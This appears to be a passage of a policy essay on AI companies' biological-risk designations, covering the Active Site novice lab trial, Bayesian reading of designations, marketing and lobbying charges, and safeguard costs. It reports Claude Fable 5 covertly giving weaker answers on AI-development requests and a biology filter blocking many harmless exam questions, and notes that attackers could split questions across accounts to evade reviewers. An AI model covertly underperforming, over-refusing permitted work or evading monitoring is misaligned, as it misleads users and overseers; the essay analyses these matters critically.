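### Does the physical bottleneck hold?

Skeptics conclude from these trials that AI helps people write about biology but cannot supply the practice, equipment and patience that laboratory work depends on. Even a novice who succeeded in the Active Site trial would have been far from making a weapon, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

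An attacker must also release what they have made. The Aum Shinrikyo cult produced enough sarin to kill hundreds of people in Tokyo in 1995, but its members released it by puncturing plastic bags with umbrella tips and killed 14, by the publication Transformer's count. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

This argument holds only if AI cannot remove the obstacles, and the trial supports it only in part. People with no training often managed the delicate work of cell culture, but many had trouble choosing DNA and reagents, a problem that better information could solve. Jasper Götting of SecureBio points out that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side. AI systems already handle planning and logistics well in some fields, so they might help a group avoid Aum's mistake.

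One reply is that models have improved. Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment found no significant difference between plans written with AI and plans written with the internet alone, whereas its own similar trial in 2025 found a large one. Laboratory results could change just as quickly. In August 2026 the company said that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, as the Hindustan Times reported.

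Supporting this reply would require evidence that newer models avoid the specific errors that held novices back in 2025, and that novices benefit as a result. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. The nearest substitute is *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a written test in which models adapt laboratory protocols in 149 ways that scientists had needed in real experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the eight other models scored between 34% and 47%. A scientist can catch many of the remaining mistakes, but a novice may not. However, users have fewer chances to go wrong when a model designs the DNA for them than when it only gives advice.

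Another reply is that the eight-week trial was too short. Anthropic's definition of its threshold allowed a novice to have funding and up to a year, whereas Active Site's participants had at most 156 hours and could not study at home. A determined attacker would surely get further, but more time would also help people without AI, and uplift depends on the difference between the groups. The cell culture results suggest that part of AI's benefit is speed. If the internet group would have caught up given another month, a longer trial would find less uplift. The reply holds only if AI gets people past obstacles they could not overcome alone in any reasonable time.

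The last reply is that so few people finished that a real difference could have gone undetected. This criticism of the headline result is correct, but it does not show that a difference exists. Showing one would require the AI group's lead at the intermediate steps to turn into more completed projects, and in DNA assembly that lead disappeared at the final step.

A larger trial could settle this point. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the nonprofit Active Site commits to repeating and refining the study. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could afford to run a larger trial too.

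## How far a designation should raise an estimate of danger

Until someone publishes a larger trial, people have to decide what to conclude from the designations. They tend to draw three different conclusions: that the model can significantly help a novice make a weapon, that an attack has become more likely, and that the developer does not know whether the model has this capability.

A precautionary designation directly supports only the claim that the company could not rule out a dangerous capability, because that is all the company has announced. It is also some evidence that the model has the capability, since a company is less likely to rule out an ability its model has than one it lacks. Estimating risk from capability requires further assumptions about who would want to attack, what skills and materials they would still lack, and who might stop them.

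A company that demands strong evidence of safety could say "we could not rule it out" about a model it thought had a 5% chance of being dangerous, or a 60% chance. The phrase therefore doesn't give a probability, though it may sound like roughly even odds.

### From capability to risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, estimates how much a dangerous capability would add to the chance of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. Righetti combined six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, how often someone would stop them, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die. Developers' tests mostly concern laboratory skill, which is only one of the six.

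Righetti then supposed that AI had passed two demanding thresholds: enabling an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates in a randomized trial to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and helping to produce attack plans that a panel of experts considered satisfactory. He estimated that the number of people able to engineer a virus would then rise from 89,000 to 981,000, but that the annual chance of an epidemic would rise less steeply, from 0.15% to about 1%.

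The risk rises less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable have less training, and Righetti thought they would be much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. He did assume, though, that AI would double the share of less-trained people who try. His estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range around the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals his central estimate without the AI.

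Other forecasters also expected risk to rise with capability, though by different amounts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

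The Forecasting Research Institute found a weaker link between laboratory uplift and estimated danger when it surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about the Active Site trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group's median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus roughly doubled the estimated risk, perhaps partly because the survey's definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with how much chatbots help novices.

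The 2025 designations did not establish anything as strong as Righetti's scenario. Neither company's definition requires a particular increase in the number of people who succeed. The Active Site trial tested tasks easier than making influenza, and its results were hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about seven percentage points.

Righetti's higher figure also assumes that nobody adds protections, but a designation brings protections. A reader could therefore reasonably raise their estimate of what Claude Opus 4 can do and still consider it less risky than a similar model whose developer had neither tested nor protected it.

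### Revising an estimate after a designation

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. For a designation, it is:

P(capable | designated) = P(designated | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(designated)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(capable) is the prior, the probability a reader assigned before learning of the designation, and the result is the posterior, the probability they should assign afterwards. To apply the rule, a reader needs to estimate how often the company would designate a model that lacked the capability and how often it would designate one that had it.

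The probabilities in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can significantly help a novice. Suppose also that the developer's rule-out procedure leads it to designate 95% of capable models and 40% of models that are not capable.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be capable, and the developer would designate 95 of them. It would also designate 360 of the other 900. Only 95 of the 455 designated models would be capable, so a designation should roughly double the reader's estimate, from 10% to about 21%, but the designated model would still probably not be capable.

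The table compares this with other procedures, again using invented numbers and a prior of 10%:

| What the developer does | Chance of designating a capable model | Chance of designating a model that is not capable | Estimate after a designation | Estimate without a designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designates unless it can rule the danger out | 95% | 40% | 21% | 1% |
| Designates only on strong evidence (rule-in) | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4% |
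| Designates every new model | 100% | 100% | 10% | Does not arise |
| Does not test or designate | 0% | 0% | Does not arise | 10% |

A designation is much better evidence of dangerous capability under the rule-in procedure than under the rule-out procedure, but the developer would release 40% of its capable models without the stronger protections, instead of 5%.

Under the rule-out procedure, a clearance is stronger evidence than a designation. A designation multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 2.4, while a clearance divides them by 12. Ho and Berg likewise found poor scores on written biology tests reassuring but good ones "highly ambiguous".

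If Anthropic's procedure was as strict as the hypothetical one, its clearance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 was more informative than its designation of Opus 4 in May. But the value of a clearance depends on how reliably the developer catches capable models. If the developer mistakenly cleared 30% of them rather than 5%, the estimate of danger after a clearance would be about 5% instead of 1%. Some allowance for mistakes seems wise, because Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 even though the model's scores on the long virology tasks fell in the range that called for further testing.

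When a developer does not test at all, as in the last row of the table, the absence of a designation should not change anyone's estimate of danger. The same goes for companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, which had published no biological test results by mid-2025, unless a reader has reason to think they tested privately.

### Designations planned in advance

Anthropic had decided in advance to use ASL-3 for Opus 4 even if it did not find this necessary, so the chance of activation was close to 100% whether or not the model was capable, as in the third row of the table. The activation should not have changed the estimate of a reader who knew about the plan.

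However, Anthropic had not decided its test results in advance. It could have activated ASL-3 and still announced that the tests had ruled out the danger. Its report that it could not rule out the danger is therefore evidence about the model, as are the scores it published. Readers should base any change in their estimate of Opus 4's danger on that report and those scores, not on the ASL-3 label.

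OpenAI had made no such commitment, but in June 2025 it told the public to expect models with High capability soon. Suppose there was a 70% chance, another invented figure, that OpenAI would designate its next major release as High regardless of the test results, and that it would otherwise follow the rule-out procedure. The designation would then raise an estimate of 10% only to about 12%.

Readers should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A company bases its designation largely on its tests, so someone who has already revised their estimate after reading the system card should revise it less in response to the designation than someone who has not read it. For the first reader, the designation adds only what the company knows but has not published. This may matter for Opus 4, because Anthropic kept some of its biological thresholds and results private.

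### What a second company's designation adds

OpenAI and Anthropic designated different models, so their designations can support each other only on a broader claim, such as that the leading models of mid-2025 could significantly help a novice. Combining the designations this way is reasonable because Ho and Berg considered the two companies' thresholds fairly similar.

Suppose a reader again starts at 10% and both companies use the invented rule-out procedure. The first designation raises the estimate to 21%. If the companies' errors are independent, the second designation multiplies the odds by another 2.4 and raises the estimate to about 39%. If the second company repeats the first company's judgment, the estimate stays at 21%. If the second company is equally likely to repeat that judgment or to judge independently, the estimate is about 27%.

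Anthropic and OpenAI drew on many of the same outside organizations. Both used virology questions from SecureBio, which also helped build Anthropic's long virology tasks and tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. Signature Science, a national security and life sciences company, helped with the same Anthropic tasks and questioned ChatGPT agent about designing new weapons. Both companies also used laboratory-protocol questions from the research organization FutureHouse.

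If these questions make models look more useful to a novice than they are, both companies will have made the same mistake. Sharing tests lets people compare models from different developers, but it also makes two designations weaker evidence than two separate investigations would be.

The companies could also see each other's actions. OpenAI issued its warning four weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, and Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) mentioned both companies' steps. There is no evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic. But once one leading developer has said it cannot rule out a danger, another developer that clears a similar model can expect people to ask why.

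Some of the two companies' evidence was separate. Only Anthropic ran a planning trial with people, and only OpenAI commissioned the panel of seven experts. OpenAI also wrote its tacit-knowledge questions with another outside firm, Gryphon Scientific. But neither company had tested whether novices could do the physical work with its new model's help, and this is probably where both were most likely to go wrong. The second designation should therefore raise the estimate somewhat, but the invented example suggests a figure nearer to 21% than to 39%.

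### Why caution can be right when danger is unlikely

The company may have been right to act even if the estimate of danger is low. A safeguard is worth its cost if the probability of the harm times the amount of harm the safeguard would prevent exceeds that cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm. The company should pay for it if it thinks the probability of the harm is above 1%, which is $50 million divided by $5 billion.

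This is the probability of the harm, which is lower than the probability that the model has the capability. With the 21% estimate from the earlier example, the safeguard is worth buying if a capable, unprotected model would have at least about a 5% chance of leading to a harm that the safeguard would have prevented. After a clearance, the estimate falls to just under 1%, and the safeguard would not be worth buying even if a capable model were certain to cause the harm. The test result can therefore change the right decision even though it never raises the probability of danger above 50%.

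Estimates of the real stakes are much larger and much less certain. Righetti put the added harm in his scenario at about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion. His figure already accounts for attacks being unlikely. If a $50 million safeguard prevented all of that harm, it would be worth buying for one year even at a 0.05% chance that AI had the capabilities in question.

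No single company's safeguard could do that much, because an attacker can switch to another developer's model, as the group working on chikungunya did when Claude refused. A safeguard that prevented one hundredth of the harm would break even at a 5% chance of capability. The decision therefore depends less on estimates of danger than it first appears to, and more on estimates of how much harm one company's safeguards would prevent.

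Neither company has published what its protections cost in dollars. When it revised its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been able to implement ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". That leaves out the burden on others, such as a biologist whose legitimate question the filter blocks. Including this burden would raise the break-even point, though probably not close to 50%.

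If a company reasons this way, its decision shows only that it thought the probability of harm was above its break-even point, which could be 1% or much less. An outsider can therefore agree with the decision and still think the model is probably harmless. The calculation also leaves out what the company stood to gain or lose from the announcement.

### Objections to putting numbers on a designation

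The thresholds for capability are vague, though the example treats it as something a model either has or lacks. One reader might think that a model "significantly" helps if it saves a novice weeks of reading, and put the prior at 50%. Another might require the novice to end up with a working virus, and put it at 2%. If both accepted the invented rates of 95% and 40%, the designation would raise their estimates to about 70% and 5%. They might agree on every fact about the model and disagree only about what "significantly" means.

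Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own definitions. It wrote in February 2026 that its preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that testing was not advanced enough to settle whether models had passed them. A threshold like Righetti's, which specifies the task, the people and the size of the gain, would make the arithmetic more meaningful. But a developer would need a large laboratory trial to apply it, and Anthropic noted that stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

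Another objection is that people start from such different priors that the calculation cannot resolve their disagreement. A quarter of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Multiplying the odds by 2.4, as in the example, would hardly narrow that gap.

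The calculation can still help people who start from different estimates agree on how far to move them. When the Forecasting Research Institute told 65 of the survey's participants what the Active Site trial had found, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty did not change their estimates, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. The estimates also moved closer together, though participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result. If a large laboratory trial changed informed people's estimates this little, a designation based mostly on written tests should probably not raise them by much more.

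Repeated designations are a more serious problem. The High designation became as routine at OpenAI as CB-1 did at Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* matched or beat GPT-5.5 on biological tests and received the same designation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company applied it in July 2026 to all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

Once a developer has designated a model, it will almost certainly designate a stronger successor, whether or not either model has the capability. Anthropic explained that its models now pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but these tests alone do not support a strong argument that the risk is high. In the invented example, the developer would then designate perhaps 90% of models that lack the capability, rather than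 40%, and a designation would raise the estimate from 10% to only about 10.5%.

Changes in which models get the designation can still be informative. *GPT-5.5 Instant* was the first of OpenAI's Instant models, a separate line from its reasoning models, that the company treated as High in biology, so readers could learn more from its designation than from another flagship's. They would learn more still if OpenAI declared a new flagship below High and published the tests that had ruled the danger out.

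## Whether the designations are marketing, lobbying or costly caution

A designation is weaker evidence of danger if the company had something to gain by making it. Critics have accused Anthropic in particular of exaggerating danger, either to sell its models or to win rules that its rivals would struggle to follow. Other observers suspect that developers understate danger, because designating a model as dangerous costs money and can delay its release.

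### The charges and their targets

The charge that the designations are marketing starts from the fact that the same skill makes a model both dangerous and valuable. A model that can help a terrorist work out why a virus will not grow can also help a drug company do so. Anthropic often makes both points together. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5's skill in biology as a reason both to offer the model to medical researchers and to restrict it. When Anthropic (2025) explained why it worries about biological weapons, it began with examples of scientists using Claude.

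Some of the publicity for Opus 4 was also far more vivid than the carefully worded announcement. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* highlights Jared Kaplan's remark to TIME that someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". Kaplan added that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

The lobbying charge is that Anthropic wants regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes regulation to suit itself. A large company can spread the cost of testing, classifiers and security staff over billions of dollars in sales, but a startup cannot. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have a worse problem. If lawmakers required ASL-3 protections for every model as capable as Opus 4, these developers could not legally release one that capable, because users could remove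 any filter and developers cannot protect weights they have given away. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain when open ones come under scrutiny.

The best-known critics were not talking about the biological designations. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes the October 2025 attack by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. He was replying to a general essay about AI by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder.

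After Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out almost without human help, a US senator called for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. He had already warned of regulatory capture in the name of safety, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Speaking in 2026 about American limits on distributing Anthropic's most advanced models, he told a Paris trade fair, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", TechCentral.ie reported.

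In April 2026 Sacks repeated his charge about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had offered to only about 40 companies. Perry Metzger, who chairs the policy group Alliance for the Future, said the warning had made the hype spread "like wildfire", according to Entrepreneur. Anthropic's main stated concern was the model's ability to find security flaws in software.

An article in Disaster Recovery Journal addresses the designations more directly, mentioning ASL-3 by name. It calls such warnings "fear marketing" aimed partly at corporate security chiefs, and argues that state-backed attackers in China and Russia run their own models and do not care which protections Claude has. That may be true of those attackers, but Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly against novices and criminals, who are much less likely to have their own model.

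Before either company made a designation, specialists in biological weapons had complained about headlines suggesting that chatbots had put sophisticated weapons within anyone's reach (Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024). They argued that pathogens are living things that change unpredictably, so weapon makers need long trial and error however much information they have. If they are right, the danger was small even if every company was sincere.

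### Replies from Anthropic and its defenders

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His reply addresses the suggestion that Anthropic was hostile to the government, but not that it was serving itself.

*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a fuller answer that Amodei gave in August 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

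Such exemptions protect startups better than they protect open-weight developers. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models in July 2026, so a rule for the most advanced models could soon apply to models like it. Amodei told reporters that month that he had "never advocated" banning open-weight models. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) also notes that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign a letter urging Washington to leave them unrestricted. OpenAI and Google, which had both warned about their own models' biological abilities, did sign, so a wish to outlaw open-weight rivals is a poor explanation for their warnings.

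The charge that the warnings are marketing also conflicts with another criticism. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and made business harder for the whole industry. If Baker is right, the warnings are bad advertising to the public, though they might still impress corporate buyers, who care more about what a model can do than about whether people like it. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's distrust. He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

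The critics have interests of their own. Sacks invests in technology companies, and LeCun's employer relied on open models. Albergotti (2025) writes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that dismissing talk of safety as a commercial tactic is "a convenient line" for people who want AI to advance faster. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, another technology investor, took Anthropic's side.

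### The incentive to find nothing

If OpenAI finds that a model has High capability, then before release it must build the required safeguards, document them in a report for its Safety Advisory Group and publish information about them. It can skip all of this if it finds that the model falls just short. A manager with a launch date therefore has a reason to prefer the lower finding, and borderline test results make it possible to reach that finding.

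Zach Stein-Perlman suspected that companies had done something like this before the summer of 2025. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he objected to Google DeepMind's clearance of Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's treatment of o3. DeepMind published the results of six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. It justified the clearance by saying that the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". By that standard, DeepMind could clear a model that helped people through those stages most of the time.

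In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi treated the Opus 4 decision as a test of whether Anthropic would look for a technical reason to avoid its own precautions. He approved of the result because he thinks what matters is what a company can rule out.

A company could also commit both faults at different times, by clearing its models while safeguards were unfinished and announcing a danger once the safeguards were ready. The dates fit this suspicion, since both companies had tested early versions of their safeguards before making any designation. But a careful company would also build safeguards before it expected to need them, so the dates cannot distinguish between the two kinds of company.

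### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Evidence that Anthropic profits from talk of danger is a reason to discount the talk, but it does not show that Claude is harmless. Similarly, nobody takes a drug company's word without a trial, because the company wants its drug to work, but the drug may still work.

If a critic proves that a company would have designated a model whatever the tests found, readers should return to the estimate of the model's capability they held before the designation. A lower estimate would require evidence about the model itself, such as a poor result in a laboratory trial.

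Such evidence can also go against its funders' interests, as the Active Site trial went against Anthropic's. The virologists scored lower than o3 on practical questions whether or not OpenAI stood to gain from the result. But an outsider's suspicion is more useful for claims that rest on a company's private judgment, such as OpenAI's view that the models before ChatGPT agent were already "on the cusp" of High capability.

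### What the safeguards cost users and developers

A company that was seriously worried would accept losses it could have avoided, while one that wanted only publicity would announce a danger prominently and choose safeguards that paying customers hardly noticed.

The costs in 2025 were fairly low because the classifiers for Opus 4 targeted only a narrow range of material. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*, a help page about a later model, explains how software developers can detect a blocked request and automatically send it to the older Sonnet 4. Customers who do this get somewhat worse answers to a few questions. The publicity alone would be worth that small cost to a company.

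The downsides became obvious in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. These restrictions went further than Anthropic's CB-1 designation alone had required for earlier models, so they are evidence about the company's general caution as much as about designations.

An informal test by a pseudonymous user, seconds0, suggests that Fable 5's classifier was broad. It blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. With 15 questions per subject, chance could explain the gap between high-school biology and virology, but the gap between biology and mathematics is too large for that.

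In August Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. If the mix of questions stayed the same, then for every request Anthropic still wanted to divert, the original classifier had also diverted between five and six that the company later decided to allow. Fable 5 still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admits that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

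Researchers have complained about safeguards on other models too. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist describes using ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to help design a Lassa fever vaccine after Nigeria's government asked researchers for one. The scientist agrees that safeguards matter but asks whether a model could recognize good intentions. A filter can hardly judge intent from the text alone, since an attacker can also claim to be making a vaccine.

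The companies respond to this problem by vetting users. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals versions of Claude with looser restrictions on biology. This reduces the burden on established laboratories, but probably helps students, independent researchers and scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude less. Vetted access is consistent with both caution and marketing, since it keeps dangerous help away from unvetted users and can also make a product seem more desirable because few people are allowed to use it.

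Blocking biology is nevertheless a strange way to advertise a model's skill in biology. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the field where AI can do the most good, yet the biologists it most wanted to impress could not try Fable 5 on their work. The safeguards also hindered outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that in Anthropic's apps Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions in place of Fable 5. Testers who used the company's coding tool had to search logs to find out which model produced each answer.

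But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to accept these losses. It wrote that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the filter. Blocking one subject let it start selling the model to programmers, lawyers and other customers. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year by August. At that rate, losing 1% of one month's sales to a delay would have cost about $54 million. The filter may therefore have been more profitable than waiting, even though it was costly compared with releasing Fable 5 unprotected.

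Another of Fable 5's restrictions gave critics better grounds to suspect a competitive motive. Fortune (2026) reported that the model gave weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. People who build AI models may be Anthropic's rivals, whereas most biologists are possible customers. The biology filter also told users when a less powerful model was answering.

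The cautious wording of the designations is weak evidence against the charge that they are marketing. "We have not yet determined" is weak advertising, and OpenAI was still calling its biological designation precautionary in September 2026, when it could have made a stronger claim. However, a hedge does little to reduce publicity if headlines leave it out, and it protects the company if it turns out to be wrong. Anthropic made its firmest statement in its share-offering filing, and had legal reasons for making it.

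Cost is also weaker evidence of caution once a company has built its safeguards. OpenAI expects most new releases to need few additional safeguards, because it can reuse those it built for earlier ones. The first designation at each company therefore took much more money and work than later ones, and critics have a stronger case when they call the later ones a low-cost habit.

### Which companies have spoken up

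Few AI companies have said that their own models might be dangerous in biology, and far more would if such warnings were free advertising. Twenty companies have promised to publish safety frameworks since the 2024 summit in Seoul, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025) named only four companies that had given such a warning, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The list included Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold.

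xAI's designation does not fit well with the view that these announcements are marketing. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not announce until August that the model had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards. A company using the designation as marketing would have announced it at launch. The delay is more likely from a company that had not finished testing or disliked the burdens that come with such a finding.

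All four companies kept the weights of the models in question private, so they could add filters after finding a dangerous capability. For a developer that publishes its weights, the same finding would be an argument against releasing the model at all. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek therefore have the strongest incentive to find nothing. This could explain which companies have reported a danger, even if none of them were lobbying, because a company is more willing to report a danger when it can address it and still sell the product.

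### Commitments that weakened

A company motivated mainly by caution would probably keep its promises even after they start to hurt its business. The companies' record is mixed, and Anthropic's is the best documented because it promised the most.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete reported that the company had not done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added, correctly, that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, since the policy defines CBRN-4.

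The other half of the promise, a set of "warning sign evaluations" to show when a model was getting close, was missing. Their absence may have mattered a year later, when Anthropic found it hard to tell whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for novel weapons. A test fixed in advance might have been too crude to settle the question, but it would have given the company less freedom to decide after seeing the results.

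Obsolete also criticized Anthropic for making the change quietly. The main version history omitted it, although a marked-up copy of the policy on the same page showed it. A spokesperson denied that the company could change its policy at any time, noting that the board must approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure makes changes slower and better considered, but everyone who votes on them works for or oversees Anthropic.

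Just before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against employees who have, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights". Stein-Perlman argues that this probably excludes many people, and that an outside attacker who breaks into one such employee's account gains the same access. He presumes that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard, which is a reasonable guess from the timing. If it is right, Anthropic made the stronger protections easier to achieve in the same month that it announced them.

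The current version of OpenAI's rules has always allowed the company to relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar clause, which would also have required the company to press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

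The reasoning behind these clauses is sound, since one company's filter prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to remain more careful than that developer slows the decline in standards but doesn't prevent it, because the difference can be very small. The clause is also hard to invoke when a rival publishes no tests, since OpenAI would have to establish the rival model's capability itself.

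Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She thinks Anthropic had always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from present systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

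Khlaaf's charge is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the marketing theory. If the pledge was valuable as publicity, Anthropic gave up that value by withdrawing it publicly. More plausibly, the pledge had become too risky to keep, because honoring it could have meant falling behind competitors. Anthropic has accepted a slower filter, annoyed biologists and a larger security staff, but it has not been willing to lose its position to a competitor, and its designations never required it to.

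### Safety now depends on the safeguards

Stein-Perlman points out that a company can show a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe even if it has them. Until May 2025, AI companies relied on the first claim. Once they said that their best models might be dangerous in biology, they had to rely on the second, which meant stopping extremists from getting dangerous help through the companies' services and from stealing the models' weights.

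Stein-Perlman found the evidence for this uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans for their classifiers and decent evidence that the classifiers resist attack, though not a complete argument for safety. DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about how its safeguards worked. xAI said it had "deployed filters" without explaining them, and its model still answered direct questions about making sarin. Stein-Perlman allowed that xAI might have deliberately kept its filters narrow.

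The companies' evidence that they could prevent theft was weaker. Using a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND, Stein-Perlman judged that current models need the third level, because criminals could steal a model and publish it. He thought Anthropic's claim to be protected against organized criminals would be enough if true, but he doubted it because it made an exception for employees. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above the second level. He believed DeepMind's claim to be at the second level but thought that level inadequate, and he found xAI's claim to be secure against organized criminals very implausible. These are an outsider's estimates from published documents, so a company with good but secret defenses would look worse than it is.

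Stein-Perlman considers misuse of today's chatbots a relatively small problem. He worries more about later models, which states will want to steal and companies may struggle to control. He sees the biological safeguards as an early and fairly easy test, and the companies' performance on it makes him concerned about the harder ones.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, was more favorable to OpenAI. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran commends the company for designating the model High "even without definitive evidence of risk". She also praises its detailed system card, use of outside testers and plans for continuous monitoring, and recommends these practices to other developers.

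She could praise only OpenAI's decision and its openness, because she wrote before anyone could know how well the safeguards worked in practice. She asked how they would stand up to jailbreaks, how OpenAI would decide which researchers to trust, and how quickly it could catch someone trying to exploit the system. On the last point, OpenAI had concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, giving its reviewers time to notice a pattern. They would be less likely to notice one if the attacker split the questions among several accounts or several companies' chatbots, so that each reviewer saw only part of the project.

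## How lawmakers and officials have used the designations

Lawmakers can act on a company's warning without deciding why the company gave it. In 2025 California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed bills on both AI models and synthetic DNA. Supporters of these measures often mentioned biological weapons but rarely cited a designation. The official report that discussed Claude Opus 4 most directly misstated Anthropic's caveat and then omitted it.

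### The California report

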